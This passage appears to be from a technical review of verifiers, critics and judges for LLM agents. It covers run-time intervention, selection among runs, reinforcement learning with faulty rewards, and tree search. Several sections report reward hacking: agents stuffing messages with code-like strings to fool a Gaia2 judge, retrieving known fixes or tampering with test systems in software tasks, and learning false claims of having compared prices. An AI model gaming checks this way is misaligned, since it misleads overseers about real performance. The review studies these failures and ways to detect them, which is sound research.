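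The evaluation used 100 HotPotQA questions, 30 research and tool-use tasks from GAIA, and 202 household tasks from ALFWorld. The critic had no training on ALFWorld.

| Success rate | Agent alone | Best of four versions | Worst of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HotPotQA* | | | |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
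| *GAIA* | | | |
| Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| *ALFWorld* | | | |
| Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

No version helped any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. Even with the best version, MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, less than the 4 points the experiment could reliably detect. The smaller losses on GAIA are also uncertain because there were so few tasks.

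Much of MiniMax's loss came from runs that never produced an answer. On HotPotQA, the share of such runs rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. One of Qwen's runs shows how this can happen. The agent immediately identified which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, but the critic intervened at the first step. The agent then started searching, which triggered further interventions, and it ran out of steps without answering.

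### Recoveries and disruptions

Suppose an agent working alone fails a share $p$ of its tasks. Intervention saves a share $r$ of these (the recovery rate) and ruins a share $d$ of the tasks that the agent would have completed (the disruption rate). Out of all tasks, $p \cdot r$ then change from failure to success and $(1-p) \cdot d$ change from success to failure:

$$\Delta\text{success} = p \cdot r - (1 - p) \cdot d$$

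Intervention helps if this is positive, which means that $p$ must be greater than $d/(r+d)$. Vasudev and colleagues advise developers to estimate the three rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before they switch on a critic. In their own pilot, with Qwen-3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks, $p$ was 0.89, $r$ about 0.12 and $d$ about 0.56:

$$0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56 \approx 0.107 - 0.062 = 0.045$$

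This gain of 4.5 points is close to the 4.7 points that rollback gained in the pilot. The break-even failure rate is 0.56/0.68, or about 82%. For an agent that fails only 40% of its tasks, the same $r$ and $d$ would give

$$0.40 \times 0.12 - 0.60 \times 0.56 = 0.048 - 0.336 = -0.288$$

which is a loss of about 29 points.

The formula always fits the tasks used to measure its rates, because it only counts changes. It makes a prediction only when a developer applies those rates to other tasks. In the full ALFWorld experiment, Qwen failed 94% of the tasks, so the pilot's $r$ and $d$ would predict a gain of about 8 points, but rollback gained only 1 to 2. The pilot's rates therefore correctly predicted a gain but overestimated its size. The pilot's disruption rate was very uncertain because the agent solved only about five of the 50 tasks in each round.

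Some of the paper's other counts don't fit its results. It lists 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM-4.7 on HotPotQA and GAIA together. That would be a clear gain, yet no version raised GLM's success rate on either benchmark. The success rates in the table are safer evidence than the rates for individual agents.

### How much of the harm comes from false alarms

A disruption can only begin with an interruption of a run that would have succeeded, so it always starts with a false alarm. Let $h$ be the share of correct warnings that save the run and $k$ the share of false alarms that ruin it. If the verifier affects only the runs it flags, then

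$$r = \text{TNR} \cdot h, \qquad d = (1 - \text{TPR}) \cdot k$$

Better failure detection raises $r$ and lowers $d$, while $h$ and $k$ depend on the feedback and on the agent.

AUROC measures how well a critic ranks examples, which doesn't determine how many false alarms it raises at a given threshold. On HotPotQA, the critic raised many false alarms. In one round of 100 tasks, Qwen solved 58 alone, but the system intervened at least three times on 78. So at least 36 of the tasks that Qwen could solve alone had three or more interventions.

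Interrupting the agent at random, as often as the critic did, gave a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% for the critic. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the interruptions themselves cause most of the harm, however well the system chooses them. But a critic that reliably left good runs alone should have beaten random interruptions by more than two points, so this critic's warnings during live runs were probably much less accurate than one would expect from its AUROC.

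A larger critic did not predict failure any better. A 14-billion-parameter critic trained with the same settings had an AUROC of 0.905, and the best of four configurations reached 0.927. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to too little variety in the training data. They never used the larger critics to intervene, so this test doesn't show whether better predictions would have helped. Changing the threshold did not solve the problem either, as Qwen stayed 3 to 14 points below its unaided success rate at every setting from 0.4 to 0.9.

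They also calculated what a perfect critic could achieve on HotPotQA by interrupting only the runs that would otherwise fail. For comparison, they calculated the success rate from always choosing the better of two undisturbed runs:

| HotPotQA | Agent alone | Perfect critic with rollback | Perfect choice between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
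| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

For MiniMax, removing the false alarms turns a loss of about 26 points into a gain of 4. Accurate detection is therefore important for preventing harm, though the possible gain is small. Correct warnings saved only 11% to 18% of the failing runs. A fresh attempt saved 23% to 31%, so these agents did better by starting again than by continuing after a bare warning.

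Chance also affects these counts. If 11% of tasks go from failure to success when the agent is run a second time undisturbed, about as many should go from success to failure. Many of Qwen's 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions in the round of 100 tasks described above could have occurred without a critic, but chance can't explain MiniMax's much larger loss.

### Wrongly rejected runs on VisualWebArena

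False alarms did far less damage in Andrade and colleagues' experiments. On VisualWebArena, their stricter verifier wrongly rejected the agent's work on 7.4% of all tasks. The agent still succeeded on most of these (6.6% of all tasks). Only 0.8% of all tasks changed from success to failure, while 10% changed from failure to success.

The agent alone succeeded on 45% of tasks, so $r$ is about 10/55, or 18%, and $d$ is about 0.8/45, or 1.8%. The formula then gives

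$$0.55 \times 0.18 - 0.45 \times 0.018 \approx 0.09$$

which matches the measured rise from 45% to 54%. (An appendix puts the recovery rate at 14%, which fits this rise less well.) At these rates, intervention would help any agent that fails more than about 9% of its tasks, compared with 82% in the ALFWorld pilot. A much stronger agent would probably have different rates, since its failures are harder to detect.

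The verifier wrongly rejected about 16% of the successful runs, and only about one in nine of these rejections ruined the run. Correct warnings led to improvement in only about a quarter of cases. The verifier detected 71% of failures, or about 39% of all tasks, and 10% of all tasks improved.

Two of the runs show the effects of a wrong rejection. In the first, the agent answered correctly after clicking the first visible option. The verifier rejected the answer because the agent had not searched, then rejected it again because the agent had not opened the item. The agent did both and gave the same answer a third time. In the second, the user would have accepted an answer for either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the verifier demanded the cheapest option across both states. The agent couldn't find its way back to Ohio and ran out of steps.

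A correct warning can also fail because the agent can't use it. In another run, the verifier's feedback was to work out the shipping costs before leaving a review. This was correct, but the agent responded with a series of poor actions and never recovered.

### Timing, wording and the agent

Timing could explain part of the difference between the two sets of results. Vasudev and colleagues report that all the disruptions in their experiments came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to give a correct answer. On VisualWebArena, Andrade and colleagues called the verifier only when the agent tried to stop. By then the agent had an answer it could repeat if it disagreed with the criticism.

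Waiting helps only in some settings, though. With rollback on HotPotQA, allowing interruptions only after step 5 raised Qwen's success from 51% to 53%, still below the 57% it reached alone. On ALFWorld, the same delay removed the benefit of interrupting. Success was 4.3% with late rollback and 5.8% with late warnings, the same as the agent alone. An early mistake may do more harm there because a household task needs many correct actions within a limit of 15. In the experiments of Andrade and colleagues, checking every five steps did slightly better than a single check at the end, so frequent checks are not always harmful.

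The content of the warning may matter more. The critic's message told the agent to reconsider without naming a fault, so an agent with a wrong answer had to find the error itself, and the message gave an agent with a right answer a reason to abandon it. Vasudev and colleagues also tried a longer warning, written by the agent's own model. This raised Qwen's success on HotPotQA from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. They conclude that more elaborate feedback can do harm. However, the model wrote this warning using only the task, the run and the critic's alarm, so it had no new evidence about what was wrong. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of feedback from a verifier that has found a mistake.

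Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026), in *Reinforced Agent*, tested more specific comments. Their reviewer reads each proposed tool call before the system executes it and can object, for example, that the agent is booking a flight without first checking for seats. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service in three industries, feedback raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate from 48.7% to 55.8%. Choosing among five candidate responses gave 47.3% to 53.8%, depending on the method and prompt. With feedback, success rose from 41.2% to 64.0% on the telecom tasks but fell slightly on the airline and retail tasks.

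The reviewer also raised false alarms that better instructions could prevent. On a benchmark of single function calls, it rejected valid calls for lacking results, although nobody had executed them yet. An instruction not to expect results cut needless review rounds from 23% to 8%. With the best reviewer model, Ta and colleagues report that feedback corrected 36.8% of the agent's errors and made 11.7% of its correct responses wrong. The 11.7% must refer to a smaller group than all correct responses. The agent was already right on about 91% of calls where a suitable tool existed, so these rates would have lowered accuracy by about 7 points, but it rose by about one point.

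There is good evidence that agents respond differently to the same treatment. With the critic's raw probabilities, GLM-4.7 had 2.50 interruptions per HotPotQA task and MiniMax-M2.1 had 2.78. With rollback, GLM's success stayed at 70.3%, while MiniMax's fell from 64% to 38%. The small difference in interruptions can hardly explain MiniMax's drop. This result supports the advice to run a pilot with the particular agent, since the critic's accuracy alone would not have revealed that rollback could hurt MiniMax so much. No experiment has yet given the same agent both a bare alarm and an accurate explanation at the same point in a run, so the separate effects of timing and wording remain unclear.

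### Choosing among finished attempts

A verifier that only chooses among finished runs can't derail an agent, but it can still select a failed run over a successful one. The ceilings for choosing between two runs assume a perfect judge. Vasudev and colleagues also tested their actual critic on tasks where one run had succeeded and the other had failed. It chose the successful run on 7 of 11 such tasks for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen, which changed overall success by +1.5 and −2.6 points. These samples are too small to settle much, but they don't support the idea that this critic was better at selecting than at intervening.

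*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* provides stronger evidence for selecting among several runs. The agent attempted each of 361 OSWorld tasks ten times. A model compared the screenshots before and after every action and described what had changed. A judge then read all ten accounts together and chose one run. Success rose from 62.6% to 69.9% with GPT-5 and from 49.8% to 60.2% with GPT-5 Mini. When an adapted version of WebJudge instead scored each GPT-5 Mini run separately from 1 to 5, success was only 50.4%. A lenient judge may give many runs the same high score, so that the choice among them is random. Comparing runs directly forces the judge to look for differences, although the written accounts may also have helped.

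These gains take a lot of compute. One GPT-5 run took about 35 model calls and 15 minutes, so ten runs took about 350 calls before judging began.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several complete runs also did worse than tree search in an earlier experiment by Koh and colleagues. On 200 VisualWebArena tasks, the success rate from choosing among runs levelled off near 30% at about seven runs. Tree search reached 32% with its smallest budget, which took about as much computation as five complete runs, and 37% with its largest.

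Like rollback, search intervenes during the run, but it can still return to a good action it has abandoned, whereas an agent may never again choose a good action that rollback has undone. *Agent Alpha* (2026) reported an OSWorld score of 77.3% for tree search, higher than the 72.6% for the best selection from ten runs. The systems used different models, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

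Andrade and colleagues tested another way to avoid interruptions, in which the agent finishes an attempt, writes notes on the verdict and starts again. Success on VisualWebArena rose by up to 21 points after three rounds with the oracle's verdicts, by up to 10.4 points with the stricter verifier, and very little with the ordinary verifier. Some of these gains must come from the extra attempts, because an agent can succeed on a second try without learning anything from its notes.

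Koh and colleagues point out that destructive actions are also harder to prevent with repeated attempts than with search, because the agent has to complete every run before the verifier can compare the runs. Ten attempts at buying the phone case could result in ten orders.

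## Does training teach the task or the verifier's mistakes?

A wrong verdict in training can affect every later run, and training uses thousands of verdicts. Andrade and colleagues' ordinary verifier, for example, would reward an agent for about half of its failures on VisualWebArena. The agent can still learn the task if these failures have little in common, but if they share a behaviour it can repeat, training may teach that behaviour instead.

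Most controlled experiments on this question use single answers, such as a maths solution or a short explanation. There is less evidence on agents that act over many steps, and the clearest cases come from two teams that found reward hacking in their own training runs.

### When errors only slow learning

Suppose the verifier's errors depend only on whether an attempt succeeded and on nothing else about it. If $p$ is the agent's true success rate and FPR the false positive rate, the verifier's acceptance rate is

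$$\text{TPR} \cdot p + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - p) = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \cdot p$$

If the verifier's true positive rate (TPR) exceeds its false positive rate (FPR), the agent can raise its acceptance rate only by succeeding more often. GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes the constant FPR and leaves the slope of acceptance rate against success rate, TPR − FPR.

On VisualWebArena, the ordinary verifier had a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 47%, which gives a slope of 0.90 − 0.53 = 0.37. The stricter verifier had 84% and 71%, which gives 0.84 − 0.29 = 0.55. If the agent's success rate rises by 10 points, the acceptance rate therefore rises by only 3.7 points with the ordinary verifier and 5.5 with the stricter one. The random variation between attempts stays about as large, so the agent needs more attempts to learn the same thing. The number of attempts needed grows roughly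 with the inverse square of the slope, so it is about seven times as high with the ordinary verifier as with a perfect one, and about three times as high with the stricter one. By this estimate, the stricter verifier is better for training, although it rejects more successes.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, most of them on single answers. In one study, researchers reversed every reward on 40% of the maths questions, which reduced the average slope to 0.2. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH500, against 75.9% with correct rewards. When they reversed the rewards on half the questions, the slope was zero and the model learned nothing.

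But the slope alone doesn't predict the result. In the same study, a Llama 3.1 model collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although the slope was still 0.4. Noise can also lower final accuracy if the developer stops training after a fixed number of steps, before the slower run has caught up.

### One mistake that reliably passes

The derivation fails if the verifier nearly always accepts one particular kind of failure. Take an invented version of the phone-case task in which the agent does one of three things. It may compare prices and buy the right case, which the verifier accepts 84% of the time. It may buy the first case without comment, which passes 20% of the time. Or it may buy the first case and claim to have compared all the prices, which passes 95% of the time. As a simple model of training, each round multiplies the share of a behaviour by $e^a$, where $a$ is its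 acceptance rate, and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%:

| Round | Compares prices (success) | Buys first, no comment | Buys first, false claim | Accepted | TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 55% | 5% | 49% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.2% | 27% | 87% | −0.11 |
| 20 | 47% | 0% | 53% | 90% | −0.11 |
| 30 | 23% | 0% | 77% | 92% | −0.11 |

Before training, this verifier looks better than either of the real ones. It accepts 26% of the failures, and the slope is 0.58. Success rises at first because training removes the purchases made without comment. But by round 10, nearly every remaining failure includes the false claim, so the verifier accepts 95% of the failures and only 84% of the successes. Success then falls while the acceptance rate keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the acceptance rate would miss the decline.

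This can happen without the agent intending to deceive, but the agent must occasionally make the false claim before training can reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues used arithmetic problems to test how much this matters. When the verifier also accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. When the trigger for the false reward was instead the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger earned and how often the model produced it before training.

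Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for the harmful case. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, and they divide the answers into correct ones ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). For each group, the vector $\bar{s}$ is the direction in which changing the weights raises the log-probability of that group fastest. If $q$ is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then training increases $q$ whenever

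$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G) \cdot (\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. For example, an agent that learns to end its runs with a confident report may make more honest reports and more false ones. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so once accepted errors are common, training can make them more common. In a small simulation, correctness rose throughout when accepted errors started at a 10% share, rose and then fell when they started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when they started at 50%.

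Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong, so copying the hint was enough to pass. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment was designed to be close to a worst case, because 30% of the demonstrations the model had learned from before GRPO were wrong answers that the verifier would accept.

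### Measuring the damage exactly

Outside such puzzles, researchers rarely know the true score of every answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute that score. An access policy allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool or the user's role, and a 4-billion-parameter model has to explain the decision. The program identifies which features determined the decision. The true score rises when the explanation cites these features and falls when it cites others.

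They trained the model for 150 steps with the exact score, and again with several flawed verifiers. These are single answers, and the true scores come from policies that the model had not seen in training. Where the table gives two numbers, they are from two runs:

| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.731 |
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 |
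| Outdated copy of the policy | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| No penalty for irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the features suffice | 0.667, 0.639 |

The verifier in the last row checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. Adding an irrelevant feature never lowers this score, so the model learned to cite more features, going from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. In the first run, the verifier's score on the new policies reached 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667.

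The verifier that checked only the decision failed in a different way. Almost every answer stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all attempts in a group received the same score, leaving no difference to learn from. Once an agent usually reaches the right outcome, it may learn nothing more from an outcome score about how it should work.

The runs with random errors on 15% and 30% of the features ended below the starting score, so the errors did more than slow learning. Even the 15% rate is heavy noise, because an error rate of 15% on each of ten features affects about 80% of the explanations. The language-model judge did no measurable harm, but Arunkumar and colleagues trained only one model with it.

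They repeated the experiment in ten runs with other software and settings and a second model family. The verifier that checked only sufficiency lowered the true score in all ten runs, by 0.017 to 0.096 compared with exact training. The average drop in the original experiment was 0.218, and several attempts to explain the difference failed. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported for this task, but its size is not.

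### Weak and strong judges

Language-model judges can also become less reliable as the model they train improves at satisfying them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer medical and scientific questions. Either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) scored each answer against a list of criteria for that question. A panel of three more capable models rechecked the answers but did not influence training.

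Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the judge had just begun to give credit and measured the share of these credits that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. So with the weak judge, a growing share of the apparent progress was on criteria that the answers did not meet. Before training, the weak judge wrongly gave credit in only 10.3% of its medical verdicts.

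The decline also appeared on HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark. The score of the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score of the model trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end of training. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way. All these models gave single answers.

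The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judges gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied a point that it had to state, or when it mentioned the right topic without making the specific claim. Verifiers can make similar mistakes when they judge agents. If a shopping agent opens the sort menu and closes it again, a lenient judge may count that as comparing prices because the agent used the right control.

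### Agents that fooled their verifiers

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent works in simulated phone apps, including email, a calendar and a shop. When an action changes something, the verifier compares that action with a reference solution. It requires exact matches for details such as the recipient of a message, and uses a language model to judge whether free text is equivalent to the reference.

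When Froger and colleagues used this verifier as a reward, the agent learned to exploit the search tasks, where the verifier checked only the final message to the user. The agent filled this message with increasingly complex strings that looked like program code. In one example, it had to find the contact with whom the user had the most events. Its reply contained a long series of nested conditions and no name, but the judge accepted it. The researchers then added a task-independent check on the message's style, which stopped the exploit in later experiments. They don't report how often the exploit had occurred.

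The full verifier appears very accurate on ordinary runs. On 450 runs that people had labelled, 99% of those it accepted were real successes, compared with 53% for a language model that judged the whole run by itself. But an agent that trains on a verifier's score can find errors that are too rare to show up in such a sample.

The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, studied agents that repair faults in real software projects. The reward was 1 if the repaired program passed its tests. An agent could also pass by finding the original developers' repair on the internet, or by changing the tests. The team searched the training runs for such shortcuts and compared how often each one led to a pass:

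| Behaviour | Share of runs | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Retrieved the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looked up the repair elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Fitted the repair to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampered with the test system | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Retrieving the solution was rare but had the highest pass rate, so training is most likely to reinforce that behaviour. Runs where the agent tampered with the test system passed less often than average, partly because the team had already closed several loopholes. These figures are only correlations, since agents may try different shortcuts on tasks of different difficulty.

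The team then added a monitor that reads the agent's commands, network requests and file changes, and lowers the reward when it finds a suspicious pattern. They tested the trained agents on three versions of SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software faults:

| Average of three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
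| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The agent without a monitor scored nearly eight points higher on the tests, but over 40% of its passes involved a detected shortcut. The main weakness of this evidence is that the monitor used in training was also used to identify clean passes, so an agent that had learned a shortcut the monitor could not detect would count as honest. Some of the flagged agents might also have solved the task without the shortcut.

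Agents trained with SeekJudge's scores performed better than agents trained with OSWorld's own scripts, so using a model as the judge does not inevitably lead to reward hacking. But the SeekJudge agents had only a few dozen training tasks, which limited their opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses.

### Does training suppress accepted errors or amplify them?

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly preserves the errors that a model already makes and the verifier accepts. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, programming tests accepted some wrong programs, but the model did not become more likely to write them over 800 training steps. Others find that reinforcement learning amplifies such errors. Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models on examples, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the models began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning,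 and their real performance collapsed.

The simple model of the phone-case task gives a theoretical reason to expect preservation. In that model, two behaviours with the same acceptance rate grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The false claim became more common relative to honest comparison only because the verifier accepted it more often. But the model treats each task separately, whereas a language model uses the same weights for all tasks, so a reward on one task affects its behaviour on others.

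Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, propose that the outcome depends on how many tasks accept the same error. Suppose the verifier accepts a certain wrong answer on a share $u$ of the tasks, and its average acceptance rate over all answers is $\bar{V}$. Where it accepts the wrong answer, the advantage is $1 - \bar{V}$. Where it rejects the answer, the advantage is $-\bar{V}$. If the model gives this answer equally often on every task and all tasks affect one another equally, the average push is

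$$u(1 - \bar{V}) + (1 - u)(-\bar{V}) = u - \bar{V}$$

With an acceptance rate of 50%, an error that passes on 10% of the tasks gets an average push of −0.4, and one that passes on 90% gets +0.4. A false claim to have compared prices might pass in almost any shopping task, so training would amplify it. If the verifier for one task lists the wrong phone case as the cheapest, buying that case gets no reward on other tasks, so training on those tasks would tend to suppress it. The formula also implies that training can amplify an error early on and suppress it later, once the acceptance rate rises above $u$.

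Li and colleagues tested this by training a tiny model of about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits. For each of 64 problems, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one, so its nominal error rate was always the same. They varied only how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. With GRPO, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell by 10 percentage points when each wrong answer passed on only one problem, and rose by 66 points when a single wrong answer passed on all of them. With another training method, the change in the shared case was small on average but varied widely between runs. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing the wrong answer made almost no difference.

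The explanation fits the conflicting studies. Faulty programming tests usually accept different wrong programs for different tasks, whereas in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment the model could overwrite the test file on every task. But Li and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis, because nobody has measured the shared errors in those larger models. Their own results also depended on the size of the updates, since training at the two largest of the five step sizes they tried amplified even the errors that passed on only one problem.

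### Stricter and stronger judges

Replacing a weak judge with a stronger one greatly reduced exploitation in the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, but it did not correct the criteria. Gupta and Joshi report that models comparing answers without the criteria preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the strong judge on 78.4% of the prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. If no criterion covers unwanted extras in an order, a stronger judge using the same criteria will not penalise them.

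Making a verifier more accurate on a fixed test may also improve training very little. In one maths study from the same review, a far more accurate verifier raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points. A process reward model that had resisted deliberate attacks could still be hacked during training.

It is less clear whether a judge should err on the strict side. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend strictness because verifiers that overrated answers did more damage in their experiments than verifiers that underrated them. A coding study with random errors also found false acceptances more harmful. At a slope of 0.3, a model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. But Arunkumar and colleagues also cite an experiment on simple maths problems in which false rejections were worse. The case for strictness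 is strongest when the agent can learn to trigger false acceptances, since it gains nothing by repeating behaviour that the judge wrongly rejects.

### Checking how the agent reached the result

The coding monitor and Gaia2's style check both catch behaviour that a check of the result would miss. A verifier can also collect better evidence about the result itself. The Qwen Team trained a model to build web pages using judges that read the source code and looked at screenshots. The model learned to write increasingly long code, which raised the scores these judges gave. Training with a judge that clicked through the finished page in a browser led to better test scores and did not cause this growth, because unnecessary code does not help the page's buttons work.

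Checks on single steps call for the same caution as other judges. In one maths experiment reported in Gupta and Joshi's review, training on scores from a process reward model, which rates individual steps, reduced a small model's accuracy from 71.1% to 31.2%. It was safer to use such a model only when every attempt in a group had failed, which limits its influence but still gives the agent something to learn from.

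Developers also must decide whether the verifier should read the agent's written reasoning. If persuasive reasoning raises the reward, the agent can learn to write persuasively without getting better at the task. Gupta and Joshi report that 43% of one model's reward gain disappeared when researchers rephrased its answers, which means that much of the gain had come from wording. Showing the verifier only the screenshots and actions removes the direct reward for persuasive reasoning, although the agent can still mislead the verifier in its final message. Withholding the reasoning also hides evidence that might explain a suspicious action, so a developer may want to read the reasoning separately without using it in the reward.

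### Audits with an independent answer

Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, one can't determine from the verifier's verdicts alone whether accepted answers are wrong. Suppose the verifier accepts the purchase of a phone case and nobody checks the price. The record of prompts, answers and scores is the same whether or not that case was the cheapest, so no analysis of the record can distinguish the two situations, however long training continues.

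Their remedy is to check some of the accepted answers against a true verdict from another source, then push the model away from the errors found. Before applying this push, the method removes the part that would change how fast the acceptance rate grows. Since every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, any reduction in accepted errors must then come with an equal increase in correct answers. On the digit task, auditing every accepted answer raised correctness from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%. The audits made no mistakes, and the task had one obvious shortcut. An agent with many rare shortcuts would probably need more auditing.

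How often a developer needs a correct verifier depends on the error. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a correct verifier on every tenth step was enough to overcome the errors that had only halted progress. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

A warning sign that is easier to compute than the panel's scores may help in practice. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the criteria in its context, then measured how probable those answers were without the criteria. This measure closely followed the panel's scores in all four main training runs and peaked within 100 steps of them. The proof rules out a guarantee for every possible pattern of errors, so a signal can still work for common patterns, but the developer has to test it against independent verdicts first.

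Auditing a verifier before training can reveal some of its faults. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher. The verifier that checked only sufficiency did this in 20.8% of comparisons, and the one that checked only the decision did it in 50.4%, which is no better than chance. These error rates, together with the direction of the verifier's errors and a short trial of how often all scores were equal, predicted how training would fail.

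Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equally many wrong acceptances from the same verifier. Removing the error shared by all problems led to higher final accuracy than removing scattered errors, by 8 points with small updates and 38 points with larger ones. A developer with limited time should therefore first stop the verifier from accepting mistakes that the agent already makes on many tasks.

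### Retraining the judge

Audits made before training become outdated as the agent changes, so a developer may have to update the judge too. In one experiment reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, a model learned to produce meaningless outputs, often empty answers, that a maths judge accepted. After the researchers trained the judge to reject the outputs they had found, the average number of false acceptances per training run fell from 655 to 42, and all eight collapses caused by false acceptances disappeared. But a new search found other outputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

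The Qwen Team updated their coding monitor after each stage of training. A reviewing agent read a sample of recent runs, giving priority to those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and the team added recurring shortcuts to the monitor's list for the next stage. They argue that no fixed reward can remain effective as agents improve. Their main comparison is between this monitor and no monitor, so it doesn't show how much the updates contributed. If the reviewing agent misses a new shortcut, the agent in training continues to receive the full reward for it.

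## Does search find better actions, and at what cost?

Search doesn't change the agent's weights, so a wrong verdict harms only the run where it occurs. But the verifier may judge dozens of pages in that run, and the search follows the highest scores. Search therefore helps only if the verifier ranks pages well and the system can return to a page it has left. Even then, it takes many more model calls and clicks than a single attempt without search.

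### What a better ranking is worth

Koh and colleagues measured the effect of the ranking by keeping their GPT-4o agent and changing only the value function. These are the results on 200 VisualWebArena tasks, with the percentages also converted to counts:

| Value function | Success rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% | 49 |
| GPT-4o, one judgement per page | 28.5% | 57 |
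| LLaVA, 20 judgements averaged | 30.0% | 60 |
| GPT-4o, 5 judgements averaged | 32.5% | 65 |
| GPT-4o, 20 judgements averaged | 37.0% | 74 |
| The benchmark's true reward | 43.5% | 87 |

With one judgement per page, the agent completed only eight more tasks with search than without it. Averaging 20 judgements per page raised the total by another 17. LLaVA, an open model with 34 billion parameters that saw only the current screenshot, did about as well with 20 judgements as GPT-4o did with one.

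Averaging helped here, although voting over eight verdicts had barely improved Andrade and colleagues' verifier. An average includes the minority judgements that a vote discards, and a search can use them because it only has to rank the pages.

With the true reward, which is 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, the search solved 13 more tasks. A verifier that also recognised promising unfinished work might do better still. Even with a perfect check of the goal, the search failed on 113 of the 200 tasks because the agent never proposed the right actions, the search ran out of pages, or the task needed more than the five actions allowed.

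### How accurate the verifier has to be

A simpler alternative to tree search is re-ranking, where the agent finishes several attempts and the verifier picks one. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, asked how accurate a verifier must be for tree search to be the better choice. CodeLlama-13B, a small model for programming, wrote database queries and short programs that solve maths problems. The tree search built each query or program one clause or line at a time and scored partial versions by completing them in several ways.

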